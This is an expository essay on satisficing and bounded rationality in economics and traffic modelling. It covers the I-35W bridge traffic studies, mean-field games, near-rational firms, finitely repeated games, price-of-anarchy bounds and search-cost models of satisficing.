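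The average trip takes 25.0 minutes both before and after these works. If 60 drivers had started on road A, the same works would have shortened the average trip permanently, from 26 minutes to 25. In a three-road example from Guo and Liu (2011), *Bounded Rationality and Irreversible Network Change*, a lane closes for 20 days and reopens, after which total travel time settles 0.3 per cent higher than before and one of the other roads carries almost 50 per cent more traffic. They suggest that planners could use a temporary closure to move traffic into a better pattern, but would have to check carefully that the new pattern is better.

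Guo and Liu wanted to explain why traffic on the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis was lower after the bridge was rebuilt. The original collapsed into the Mississippi on 1 August 2007, and its replacement opened on 18 September 2008. Between six and ten on a weekday morning, about 36,000 vehicles crossed the bridge in late 2006 and about 28,000 in late 2008, a fall of 22 per cent. Guo and Liu simulated the region's network of 22,476 road links with drivers who accept routes up to 10 per cent slower than the fastest. On each simulated day, traffic moves part of the way towards the nearest pattern that uses only acceptable routes. In the simulation, the bridge carried 29 per cent less traffic after it reopened than before it collapsed.

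A standard model would have predicted no lasting change. If the time on each road depends only on that road's own traffic, and rises with it, user equilibrium allows only one level of traffic on each road. Traffic therefore returns to its old pattern once the network is restored. The same is true of stochastic user equilibrium, which Carlos Daganzo and Yosef Sheffi introduced in 1977. In their model, drivers misjudge travel times and take the route that seems fastest to them. The bridge case thus helps distinguish satisficing from noise, because misjudging travel times does not by itself make drivers stick to a detour after the closure ends.

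*Day-to-Day Dynamic Traffic Assignment with Imperfect Information, Bounded Rationality and Information Sharing* (2018) gives drivers both an indifference band and random errors of perception. If the errors are new each day, the effect of a closure should fade, because a driver who loses almost five minutes a day will eventually overestimate the loss and switch.

The match between 29 and 22 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guo and Liu chose the 10 per cent tolerance instead of estimating it and had to start from a calculated user equilibrium, as they had no traffic counts for local roads. Optimising drivers may also fail to return if delays on one road depend on traffic on another, since there can then be several user equilibria. The 2008 economic downturn was another possible cause. Di reports a fall from 140,000 to 100,000 crossings a day and argues that travel in the region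 declined too little to explain that drop. Traffic on the nearby I-94 bridge, which was part of the official detour, returned to its original level. That counts against a general slump in travel, but it also means that the missing drivers had not simply stayed there.

### How often do drivers take the fastest route?

The reopening also produced data on individual drivers. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, analysed GPS records from 143 people in the Minneapolis area over up to 13 weeks in 2008. They identified the fastest route for each trip from the participants' own speeds on each road at that time of day. Of 25,157 trips, 34 per cent followed the fastest route exactly, and 40 per cent did if up to a tenth of the route was allowed to differ. For the 6,059 trips between home and work, which are usually longer and offer more alternatives, the shares were 13.5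 and 21.7 per cent.

About half of these drivers' trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90 per cent took less than five minutes longer. The data clearly contradict the assumption that everybody takes the fastest route. They fit the assumption that drivers tolerate a delay of about five minutes, but a tolerance that large would be hard to contradict. Five minutes is a fifth of the average commute in the area, and on a short trip nearly every sensible route is within five minutes of the fastest.

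A slower route also doesn't prove that a driver is satisficing. Some drivers may not know the faster route, and others may prefer a road with fewer traffic lights or a more reliable travel time. Zhu and Levinson could not detect short stops with the engine running, so some drivers may have taken a slower route to drop off a child. They had also recruited people whose commute the new bridge was likely to affect, so a few may have been trying out new routes.

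As a sharper test, Di used the same GPS records to examine whether commuters switched to the new bridge only if it saved them more than a certain amount of time. The University of Michigan's *Traffic Behavioral Study on the Effects of the I-35W Bridge Collapse* describes this as the first estimate of such thresholds, called indifference bands, from GPS data. For the 78 commuters studied, Di estimated separate bands for former users of the old bridge and for people who had never used it, and found that the two groups behaved differently. If drivers cared only about saving time, their past use of the old bridge shouldn't matter, so habit or familiarity probably plays a part as well.

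In *Route choice dynamics after a link restoration*, Carrion and Levinson (2012) tracked which bridge commuters chose each day. By Di's account, commuters might abandon a route when its travel time exceeded a certain margin, which differed between people. This margin resembles a threshold that each driver applies to their own trip.

Total traffic may be close to user equilibrium even if many individual drivers do not take the fastest route. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018), in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, studied about 190,000 trips by taxis carrying passengers in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on a single weekday. Only 28 per cent of the trips followed the fastest route given the traffic at the time, or 38 per cent if up to a tenth of the route could differ. Routes calculated for empty roads matched the taxis' routes about as often.

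They then added up the taxis passing each junction and compared the totals with what they would have been if every taxi had taken the fastest route. The hypothetical totals accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the real ones. The figure was 75 per cent for the fastest routes on empty roads and 60 per cent for routes chosen to reduce everybody's total travel time. Individual drivers' departures from the fastest route therefore seem largely to cancel out. The 89 per cent somewhat overstates how well user equilibrium predicts traffic, because all the comparisons use the real starting points and destinations, which already determine much of the pattern. The test also used observed travel times, whereas a planner making a forecast has to calculate them. Still, a planner who only needs traffic volumes may do well with user equilibrium, even though it is wrong about most individual trips.

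### One player facing a crowd

Mean-field games use the size of the population to simplify the problem. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions developed them in the mid-2000s, as did Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, working independently. In the basic version, all players have the same options and preferences, and a player's payoff depends on the others only through their distribution, such as the share on each road or the share who are ill. One person acting differently hardly changes the distribution, so modellers need to study only one representative player, who takes it as given.

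An epidemic is a common example. Every day, each person decides whether to go out or stay at home, and the risk of going out depends on how many others are infected. To find an equilibrium, we guess how the infected share will develop and work out the best plan for one person who expects this. We then calculate how the infected share would develop if everybody followed that plan. If the result agrees with the guess, we have an equilibrium. If μ stands for the path of the distribution and π for the plan, an equilibrium is a pair in which

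π is a best response to μ, and μ is the path that results when everybody follows π.

Such a pair is called a fixed point because going once round the loop gives the same pair again. The calculation is no harder for a million players than for a thousand, since it doesn't model each player separately.

No real population is infinite, so the solution is only approximately right. Take the two roads again, and suppose that they get wider in proportion to the population. If everybody tosses a fair coin, a driver too small to affect traffic has no reason to do otherwise, but one of 100 drivers does affect it. This driver can expect a trip of 25.15 minutes on road A and 25.10 on road B, so always taking B would save 1.5 seconds on average compared with tossing a coin. With 10,000 drivers the saving is 0.015 seconds. (These are savings expected in advance, not regrets after hearing the traffic report.)

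The coin toss is an exact equilibrium of the infinite game and an ε-equilibrium of the finite one, and ε shrinks as the population grows. *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* (Eich, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) cites a general theorem to this effect, which requires that payoffs and the chances of moving from one state to another change only slightly when the distribution changes slightly.

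Players can therefore be nearly optimal just because there are many of them. They ignore their own influence and chance fluctuations in what the others do, but in a large population this barely worsens their outcomes. Finding that everybody is within a second or two of the best outcome therefore doesn't show that they are satisficing.

If the representative driver tolerates a loss of five minutes, any share between 40 and 60 per cent on road A is a fixed point, so boundedly rational user equilibrium is already a simple mean-field game with satisficing players. Most recent work on boundedly rational mean-field games changes other assumptions.

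### Noise, short plans and wrong forecasts

Eich and colleagues bring quantal response equilibrium into mean-field games. Their players see the value of each action with a random error and choose the one that looks best. In the most common version, applied to the two roads, a driver takes road A with probability

1/(1 + exp((time on A − time on B)/α)),

where α measures the noise. If α is close to zero, drivers almost always choose the faster road, and if it is very large, they practically toss a coin.

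Noise can shift the equilibrium. Suppose road A becomes five minutes quicker at every level of traffic. The Nash split is then 60 per cent on A and 40 on B. With α at 12.5 minutes, drivers settle at 55 and 45 per cent instead, and road B takes two and a half minutes longer than road A. If drivers tolerated a loss of two and a half minutes, this split would also be stable, but so would every other split from 55 to 65 per cent on A. The noisy drivers have only one equilibrium, and they keep changing roads at random even after they reach it.

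Noise can also make an equilibrium easier to find. The obvious method is to start with a guess and repeat the loop. On the original two roads, this fails if players respond optimally, because they all keep switching to whichever road was faster in the last round. With noisy responses, the method reaches the even split from any starting point if α is above 12.5 minutes. But that is a lot of noise, since about 40 per cent of drivers would then take a road that is five minutes slower. Eich and colleagues prove that the method works in general if α is large enough, but they acknowledge that this requirement limits its use. They therefore also adapt a method that averages over earlier rounds, which converged quickly in their simulated epidemic.

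In their other model, players plan only a certain number of steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. For example, someone deciding whether to go out during an epidemic might consider the risk this week but not the infections that will follow next month. In a game with randomly generated payoffs, shorter plans led to equilibria further from the one that players with full foresight would reach.

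Neither kind of player is satisficing, because neither has a standard that would make a second-best action acceptable. The noisy player tries to find the best action but misjudges it, and the short-sighted player chooses the best plan for the period they consider.

Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality*, add caution to the noise. Their players are unsure how the population starts out, for example how many people are already infected, and they give extra weight to the bad cases. If an action costs Cₖ with probability pₖ, a player treats it like a certain cost of

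(1/τ) log(Σ pₖ exp(τCₖ)),

where a larger τ means more caution. Suppose that going out costs 1 if nobody is infected and 10 if some people are, and that the chance of infections is 1 per cent. The average cost is 1.09, but with τ = 1 the player acts as if it were 5.4.

Jeloka and colleagues prove that their solution is also approximately an equilibrium when the population is large but finite. This result applies to the adjusted costs, which these players optimise instead of average payoff, so their average payoff may still be far from the best they could achieve. In a simulated epidemic, the cautious policy had the third-highest average payoff of six policies. In a game about avoiding crowds, the differences between the six were smaller than the margin of error. The cautious policy scores best on the paper's main measure of robustness, but that measure is a policy's distance from this cautious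 kind of equilibrium, so the cautious policy scores zero by definition.

*Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations* (Moll and Ryzhik, 2025) drops the assumption that players forecast the population correctly. Households deciding how much to save need to predict interest rates and wages. In one standard model, these depend only on average wealth and average income. But rich and poor households save differently, so to predict average wealth correctly, a household has to know how wealth is distributed and what everybody else will do. If shocks such as a change in productivity hit the whole economy, the entire distribution becomes a variable in each household's calculation, and economists have nicknamed the resulting equation the "Monster equation".

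In Moll and Ryzhik's version, households may instead believe that interest rates and wages follow some simple random process. They choose the best savings plan given this belief, which is a far smaller problem. Their plans determine how the actual distribution of wealth changes, and actual interest rates and wages may differ from what they expected. If the modeller assumes the beliefs, households can keep erring in the same direction for years. Moll and Ryzhik therefore also describe households that update their beliefs as they observe new prices.

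Some models of very large populations give up rational expectations but explicitly "retain rationality", because every household still maximises. By contrast, a household that saved until it had three months' wages in the bank and then stopped would be satisficing, and would not need to forecast interest rates.

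## When do small departures from optimal play change the outcome for everyone?

A household that stops saving once it has three months' wages in the bank may be only slightly worse off than one that works out the best plan. An economist forecasting interest rates can sometimes ignore the difference. But a choice that barely hurts the household can still affect other people, and their reactions may shrink or multiply the effect.

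### Small for one firm, large for the next

In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen called behaviour near-rational if a person would gain very little by switching to the best choice. They argued that such behaviour can affect an economy far more than it harms the people who engage in it.

In Dixon's simulated markets, two firms compete, and each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9 at the Nash equilibrium. If one firm produces 10 per cent more than this, its own profit falls by 1 per cent and its competitor's falls by 10 per cent. If it produces 1 per cent more, its profit falls by 0.01 per cent and its competitor's by 1 per cent.

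A firm that produces slightly more than its best output gains almost as much from the extra sales as it loses from the lower price, so its own loss grows with the square of its error. A competitor suffers the lower price without the extra sales, so its loss grows in proportion to the error. Because the firm's own loss is so small near its best output, even a very small payoff tolerance can allow a noticeable difference in behaviour. A firm that accepts a loss of 1 per cent may be 10 per cent away from its best output, and a tolerance a hundred times smaller makes the permitted error only ten times smaller.

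Akerlof and Yellen used small departures from optimal play to explain why a change in the money supply can affect production and jobs. A firm loses little by leaving its price unchanged for a while, but if many firms do so, a fall in demand reduces output instead of prices. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* shows that demand can also change output in a competitive market if some firms follow the near-rational policy of hiring and producing more whenever demand rises.

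The argument applies only when a player's payoff is flat near its peak. It may not apply when two shops sell identical goods, because the one that charges slightly more may lose all its customers. The payoff isn't flat in the two-road example either, since a driver who takes a road that is two minutes slower loses two minutes.

The size of the effect also depends on whether the equilibrium was already the best outcome for the group. In the example, an extra unit costs nothing to make and is worth 1/3 to the customer, so the firm's overproduction raises the combined gains of firms and customers roughly in proportion to the error. If the price already equalled the cost of production, the effect on combined gains would also grow only with the square of the error.

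### When the others react

Economists call actions strategic complements if an increase by one player gives the others a reason to increase theirs, and strategic substitutes if it gives them a reason to do less. Prices are often complements, because a firm can usually charge more when its competitors do. Quantities are typically substitutes, and so are drivers' choices of road, because traffic on a road discourages others from using it.

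Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, studied how this difference affects a population in which only some people optimise. In a simple version, everybody starts at 0, and then a shock changes each player's best action to

1 + β × the average action,

where β is positive if actions reinforce one another and negative if they offset one another. If everybody optimises, the average A satisfies A = 1 + βA, so it rises to 1/(1 − β). That is 5 for β = 0.8 and 0.56 for β = −0.8.

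If 20 per cent of the players stay at 0, perhaps because their old action is still good enough for them, the average satisfies A = 0.8(1 + βA). For β = 0.8 it reaches 2.22, which is 44 per cent of the full response. For β = −0.8 it reaches 0.49, or 88 per cent. The table gives the average as a percentage of the full response for other shares of players who do not respond.

| Share who stay at 0 | β = 0.8 | β = 0 | β = −0.8 |
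|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 95% | 97% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% | 88% |
| 50% | 17% | 50% | 64% |

With β = 0.8, the optimisers raise their actions less than they would if everybody optimised, because the average rises less. With β = −0.8, they move 10 per cent further than they would if everybody optimised. At β = 0.8, where actions strongly reinforce one another, 5 per cent of inert players reduce the average response about as much as 20 per cent would if players did not affect one another.

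A tolerance has a similar effect even if everybody adjusts. If all players stop 0.1 short of their best action, the average falls short of the equilibrium by 0.1/(1 − β), which is 0.5 for β = 0.8 and less than 0.06, a ninth as much, for β = −0.8.

Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, asked whether sophisticated or naive people have disproportionate influence on a whole economy in the reinforcing case. In the simple version above, naive people do.

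The number of people who make mistakes may depend on β, as Fehr and Tyran (2005) argue in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*. Suppose the shock would move everybody by 10 if everybody optimised, whether actions reinforce or offset one another. If 20 per cent stay put, the optimisers move by 5.6 when actions reinforce one another and by 11 when they offset one another. Those who stay put are then about twice as far from their best action with offsetting actions. If losses grow with the square of the error, they lose almost four times as much, so they have more reason to correct their mistake.

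This argument applies to shocks with the same total effect. If the shocks instead have the same initial size, as in the table, optimisers adjust more when actions reinforce one another, and players who don't adjust lose more.

### Setting prices in the laboratory

Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested the reinforcing case in an experiment published in 2001. Players acted as firms in groups of four. In every round, each player chose a price from 1 to 30 and stated the average price they expected from the other three. A table listed the payoff for every combination of a player's own price and the others' average price. A player with a forecast only had to find the highest payoff in one column, so forecasting was the hard part.

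After 20 rounds the experimenters cut the money supply in the game by two thirds and handed out new tables. The average equilibrium price fell from 18 to 6, but each player's equilibrium payoff would still buy as much as before. Players who understood this and trusted the others to understand it could have moved to the new equilibrium at once.

Some groups had tables of real payoffs. Others had tables of nominal payoffs, which players had to divide by the others' average price to find the real ones. For example, charging 27 when the others averaged 15 earned a nominal 600, or 40 in real terms. After the cut, charging 9 when the others averaged 5 earned a nominal 200, also 40 in real terms. The best price for any given average was the same in both versions, so a difference in behaviour had to come from money illusion, the habit of treating nominal amounts as if they were real, or from a belief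 that others had it.

Before the cut, prices quickly reached the equilibrium with both kinds of payoff table. Afterwards they fell to the new equilibrium fairly quickly when the tables showed real payoffs, but very slowly when they showed nominal ones. Fehr and Tyran had designed the game so that money illusion would have little effect on individual choices, and they attribute the delay to the way prices reinforce one another. A player who suspects that the others will cut their prices slowly does best to cut slowly too.

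A best reply earned 40 in real terms, whatever the others charged. Fehr and Tyran chose this payoff because players in pilot experiments had adjusted more slowly when they could gain from keeping prices high together. Collusion therefore does not explain the slow adjustment in the main experiment.

*Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2008) compared games in which players' prices were strategic substitutes with games in which they were strategic complements. Prices reached the new equilibrium extremely quickly when they were substitutes. When they were complements, they adjusted very slowly, and the slow adjustment had relatively large real effects. Players looked ahead and changed their forecasts quickly with substitutes, but based their forecasts on past prices with complements.

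Some of this contrast would appear even if both groups updated their forecasts equally slowly. Suppose that players move their forecast halfway to the latest average each round and then choose the best reply. The error in the forecast is then multiplied by (1 + β)/2 each round. With β = 0.8 it shrinks by 10 per cent a round, so more than a third of it remains after ten rounds. With β = −0.8 it shrinks by 90 per cent a round, so players in the second group could learn the equilibrium within two or three rounds without being any cleverer than those in the first.

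The payoff tables may explain part of the difference in the laboratory. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) argues that some entries drew players' attention, and that these focal points differed between the two kinds of game. Changing them in new experiments reduced the difference in initial price adjustment by 59 per cent. The remaining difference seems to arise because players saw fewer strategies as viable when prices were substitutes. The contrast is therefore probably real, but the original experiments may overstate its size, at least for the first reaction to a shock.

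### Forgiving the last round

In a repeated game, a very small tolerance for suboptimal play can make an entirely different outcome stable. Suppose two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times. Each gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Optimising players defect in the last round, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Both know this, so neither can gain later by cooperating in the second-last round, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the only equilibrium outcome is defection throughout.

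Now suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects. The best way to exploit this is to defect in the last round only, which gains 2. Anyone who defects earlier also gains 2 once, but then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Over T rounds the best possible gain therefore averages 2/T per round. With 40 rounds this is 0.05, so players who tolerate an average loss of 0.05 per round can cooperate to the end, and each then earns 2 more per round than in the exact equilibrium. They may still defect throughout, since every exact equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium.

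The outcome depends largely on when the players judge the loss. In the last round, a player who considers only the rest of the game would give up 2 by cooperating, not 0.05. If players apply the tolerance afresh to the average over the remaining rounds, they defect in the last 39 rounds but can still cooperate before that, which in a game of 1,000 rounds means the first 961.

Roy Radner applied ε-equilibrium to firms in 1980, in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. His firms choose quantities over a finite number of rounds and are content to come close to their best reply. Unlike Dixon's firms, they can collude without aspiring to the average profit. Collusion can last for most of the industry's life if that life is long compared with the number of firms. If there are many firms compared with the number of rounds, all the ε-equilibria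 are close to perfect competition.

With more firms, an industry must last longer before collusion is stable. Suppose the market grows with the number of firms N, so the price is 1 minus the average output per firm, and production costs nothing. If all the firms collude, each sells 1/2 and earns 1/4 per round. A firm that cheats in the last round can gain up to (N − 1)²/(16N), because it takes sales from all the others. With a tolerance of 0.01 per round, collusion is stable if the industry lasts at least four rounds with two firms, 51 with ten, and 613 with 100.

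The result changes if the size of the market stays fixed as firms enter. With a price of 1 minus total output, a firm never gains more than 1/16 by cheating, so at a tolerance of 0.01, seven rounds are enough for any number of firms. But that tolerance is no longer small when there are many firms, since with 25 it equals a colluding firm's entire profit. Vienneau (2013), discussing Radner's paper, notes that whether a market approaches perfect competition as the number of firms grows depends on the assumptions.

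Capacity limits also reduce the gain from cheating. In the growing market with 100 firms, a firm gains most from cheating by selling about fifty times as much as before, which few real firms could do. If firms can at most double their output, the gain stays below 1/4, and 25 rounds are enough for any number of firms.

### How much can a tolerance cost the whole group?

Computer scientists have looked for upper limits on the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any combination of strategies could achieve. Roughgarden (2015) explains in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that such a limit means little if it holds only for players who have reached an exact equilibrium.

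Many proofs of such limits follow one pattern, which also covers players with a tolerance. Let C be the total cost now and C* the lowest possible. Imagine each player switching alone to their part of the best profile, and add up the costs they would face. Suppose that in a given class of games this sum is never more than λC* + μC, where λ and μ are fixed numbers and μ is below 1. In a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so C is at most λC* + μC, and the ratio C/C* is at most λ/(1 − μ). If players tolerate costs up to a fraction ε above what they could get by switching, the limit becomes

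(1 + ε)λ / (1 − (1 + ε)μ).

If travel time rises linearly with traffic and each driver has a negligible effect, λ is 1 and μ is 1/4. Total travel time at the worst equilibrium is then at most 1.33 times the minimum when drivers optimise exactly, and 1.52 times with a tolerance of 10 per cent. If single players are large enough to slow one another noticeably, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3, and the corresponding limits are 2.5 and 2.89. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis proved these limits in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (2008) and constructed games that attain them. Roughgarden had already found the limit for negligible drivers with tolerances of up to 100 per cent.

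The limits worsen only gradually here because μ is small. If μ were 0.9, a tolerance of 10 per cent would multiply the limit by eleven. In games that follow the pattern, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* extends the limit to coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain on average by committing to a single action in advance. For these equilibria, a small tolerance raises the limit by at most an amount proportional to the tolerance.

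A tolerance can also help. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes, and another takes 60 minutes if everybody uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. Optimising drivers all take the second road, and every trip takes 60 minutes. If drivers accept trips up to 10 per cent longer than the quickest alternative, 9 per cent of them can stay on the first road, and the average trip falls to 55 minutes. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that with a tolerance of 100 per cent, the best possible profile is always an ε-equilibrium in games with straight-line costs. But the tolerance does not ensure that players reach that profile, and it also allows worse ones.

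*On the Price of Satisficing in Network User Equilibria* (Takalloo and Kwon, 2019) compares the worst outcome under a tolerance with the exact equilibrium instead of the ideal. One of its examples, taken from Christodoulou and colleagues, is a ring. Suppose the ring has 21 equal links and is so narrow that oncoming traffic slows drivers as much as traffic ahead of them. Every trip covers 11 links clockwise or 10 anticlockwise, and the time to cross a link grows with the fourth power of its traffic.

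In the exact equilibrium, everybody takes the short way and each trip takes 20 minutes. If everybody takes the long way, each link carries 10 per cent more traffic and each trip takes 32 minutes. A driver who switched to the short way alone would use fewer links, but they would be just as crowded, so the trip would still take 29 minutes. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, everybody may keep going the long way because switching alone saves only three minutes, even though each driver would save twelve if everybody switched.

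If travel times are polynomials of degree n, trips on the ring take (1 + κ)ⁿ⁺¹ times as long as in the exact equilibrium, where κ is the tolerated fraction. Takalloo and Kwon prove that this ratio is no higher on any other network if the tolerance is small enough to meet a further condition. Without that condition, the proven limit for a tolerance of 10 per cent and n = 4 is 2.67 instead of 1.61.

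Ordinary networks seem to be much less fragile. Takalloo and Kwon computed bad equilibria for a network with nine junctions and for a standard test network based on Sioux Falls. The losses were far below the theoretical limit, though their method can miss the worst equilibrium, so the true losses may be somewhat larger. On the two roads, drivers who tolerate 10 per cent can make the average trip at most 1.6 per cent longer than the ideal, although the general limit allows 52 per cent.

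All these ratios assume that drivers tolerate a trip that is some percentage longer than their fastest option. If they instead tolerate a fixed number of extra minutes, the ratio has no upper limit, as *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (2024) shows with two roads whose travel times never change. Drivers who tolerate six extra minutes may all choose a road that takes six minutes when the other takes 36 seconds. Their trips are then ten times as long as necessary, though nobody loses more than six minutes. The average loss can also exceed the tolerance, as it does on the ring, where everybody loses twelve minutes when drivers tolerate three.

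### What to inspect in a game

A modeller deciding whether to treat players as optimisers or satisficers can start by estimating how far one player's best action moves when all the others change theirs by one unit. If it moves almost as far in the same direction, a few satisficers can shift the average a long way, so it is risky to assume that everybody optimises. If it moves in the opposite direction, the assumption is safer for predicting averages, even if it is wrong about many individuals. Averages are not enough for some purposes, such as when an engineer must ensure that every call goes through and so needs to know which players fall short.

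The average loss also may not show how losses are distributed. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* distinguishes between everyone sometimes departing from optimal play and some people always doing so. An average loss of 0.05 could mean that every player gives up 0.05 in every round, or that one player in forty gives up 2. In a large population, a minority may therefore behave very differently from the rest even when the average loss is small. If one more car can block a bridge, or one firm's price cut can end a cartel, the modeller needs to know how large the biggest departures are.

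The number of rounds matters when the same players meet repeatedly and know when they will stop. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, a tolerance of 0.05 changes nothing, because defecting always gains at least 1, but over 40 rounds the same tolerance permits full cooperation. Before relying on either prediction, the modeller has to find out whether real players would weigh the gain from defecting in the last round against their payoffs from the whole game or only from the rounds that remain.

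## Is satisficing different from optimising with search costs?

Simon's house seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000, even though a better one might follow. An economist can object that this seller is optimising. Waiting for another offer takes time and money, and a seller who accounts for this may do best to accept an offer that is good enough. Satisficing would then be the same as optimising with search costs.

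### When the best rule is a threshold

Suppose a person examines options one at a time from an endless supply. Each look costs c, and an option's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the best option so far is worth r, another look improves on it with probability 1 − r, and by (1 − r)/2 on average when it does. Looking again is worthwhile as long as the expected gain exceeds the cost, so the best rule is to accept the first value above the r that solves

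c = (1 − r)²/2.

If each look costs 0.02, r is 0.8. This person examines five options on average, spends 0.1 on looking and ends up with an option worth about 0.9, which leaves 0.8. A satisficer who requires at least 0.8 behaves identically.

Setting the standard somewhat too high or too low reduces the payoff only a little. A satisficer who requires 0.7 is left with 0.78 on average, and one who requires either 0.6 or 0.9 is left with 0.75. Very high standards are much worse. Requiring 0.99 takes 100 looks on average, which cost twice what the best possible option is worth.

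Weitzman (1979) proved in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* that when each source of options has its own search cost and known odds, the best strategy gives each source a threshold. The searcher tries the source with the highest threshold first and stops when the best option found so far exceeds every remaining threshold. Suppose one source yields anything between 0 and 1, as before, and another yields 2 with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise nothing. Both cost 0.02 to try. The second is worth less on average, but its threshold is 1.8, so the searcher should try it first. A satisficer who wants 0.8 from any source has no particular reason to start with the second.

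### What the searcher has to know

The searcher must know the search cost and how likely each value is to calculate the threshold of 0.8. If the values lie between 0 and 0.75, the optimal threshold is 0.58, and a searcher who insists on at least 0.8 never stops. A satisficer whose aspiration falls after unsatisfactory results would eventually stop in either case.

An optimiser who is unsure of the odds may also lower the threshold, because a run of poor options is evidence that good ones are rare. But this optimiser must assign a probability to every set of odds that might be true and revise these probabilities after each look. This calculation is much harder than the one above, and Simon proposed satisficing because such calculations are hard. An optimal searcher who knows the odds and has an endless supply of options never lowers the threshold, so a falling threshold is evidence against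 that simple model.

### Deciding how long to decide

Calculating takes effort too. The statistician Leonard Savage observed in 1967 that, under standard theory, someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

We can try to include the effort of thinking in the problem. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, writes P for the original problem and F(P) for the problem of how much effort to spend on P. Suppose a driver who plans for T minutes finds a route that is 16/T minutes slower than the best one. Planning and delay together take T + 16/T minutes, which is lowest when the driver plans for four minutes. But working this out also takes effort, so there is a further problem of how much effort to spend on F(P), and so on in an infinite regress. Conlisk also asks why somebody who cannot solve P should be able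 to solve F(P), which is often more complicated. Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, uses the regress to question whether optimising is enough to make a choice rational.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress can be resolved. Suppose somebody can take either $100 or a sum that is zero if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. They can see the number, so they have all the information they need, but they still don't know the sum. They could try to compute it, buy a book of algorithms first, or look for advice on which book to buy. Lipman starts with the list of actions, adds every way of reducing the person's uncertainty about them, then every way of reducing uncertainty about those, and so on. The list may still be growing after infinitely many steps, but Lipman proves that if we continue beyond them, the list eventually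 stops growing. It then includes every available way of thinking further, and the person picks whatever seems best. The modeller, not the person, goes through all these steps, in order to describe the person's situation completely.

Conlisk doubts that any real decision maker faces the problem at the end of such a sequence. Lipman's solution also makes optimising compatible with almost any behaviour, because it assumes that people choose what they perceive as best, however wrong their perceptions are. A driver who takes the first tolerable road is then optimising if they believe that looking further is not worth the trouble. To predict what the driver will do, we need a theory of those beliefs, which could include a threshold that adjusts with experience.

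For practical purposes, Conlisk suggests modelling P and F(P) and ignoring the rest. The planning example supports this. A driver who plans for two or eight minutes instead of four loses only two minutes in total, so a rough guess at the planning time is good enough. But a rough guess is not an optimum, so the last step of even this approach is not optimisation.

### When the offers come from other searchers

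In a game, unlike in the cases so far, the odds often depend on other people, because the offers a player receives depend on when the other players stop searching.

Suppose many people are looking for a flatmate. Each meeting costs both people 0.02, and each of them learns how much they would value living with the other. The two values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The two move in together only if both agree, and newcomers replace the people who leave. If everybody else accepts anyone, a searcher's best threshold is 0.8, as before. If everybody else holds out for 0.8, only one in five of the people this searcher meets will agree, so the best threshold drops to 0.55. In general, if the others use the threshold s, the best reply r solves

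c = (1 − s)(1 − r)²/2.

The only threshold that is a best reply to itself is 0.66. In this equilibrium, each person's average payoff, net of the cost of the meetings, is also 0.66.

The searchers would all do better with lower standards. If everybody required only 0.57, they would be left with 0.68 on average, and any shared standard from 0.45 to 0.65 beats the equilibrium. Optimal searchers are too choosy for the good of the group, because a person who refuses somebody wastes that person's meeting as well as their own. If everybody else kept to 0.57, one person could gain slightly by becoming choosier, so these satisficers are not in a Nash equilibrium. The objection that satisficing is optimal search therefore works for a lone seller, but here no optimiser would choose the standard that is best for everybody.

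### Does competition leave only maximisers?

Optimising can also be defended without assuming that anybody calculates. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that competition selects successful firms whether they succeed by foresight or by luck, and in 1953 Friedman argued that economists can therefore treat the surviving firms as if they maximised profit. But Alchian noted that a firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible one, so survival in his account is closer to meeting a threshold than to finding an optimum.

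Conlisk reviewed the formal models of this argument and found it "highly conditional". If optimising is expensive, a firm with a cheap rule of thumb may be fitter. The argument is weaker still for individuals, since people who shop badly have a lower standard of living but do not go out of business. Some theorists reply that tricksters could keep taking money from anyone who follows crude rules, but Conlisk answers that people can slam the door or hang up the phone.

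Competition can also eliminate firms that maximise profit. In Dixon's two-firm markets, a firm that produces slightly more than the profit-maximising amount reduces its competitor's profit more than its own. If investors close whichever firm earns less, they will therefore close the maximising firm.

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that maximising can shorten a firm's life. Suppose a firm gains one unit of money in a year with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise loses one. It cannot borrow, so it closes when its reserves run out. If the owners value a unit received next year at 0.975 units today, they do best to withdraw everything above a reserve of five. From a full reserve, the firm then lasts 74 years on average, and it is certain to close because a long enough run of losses must eventually come. If it instead kept all its gains from then on, it would have an 87 per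 cent chance of surviving forever. It would still have some chance of surviving forever if it paid a regular dividend below its average gain of 0.2 a year.

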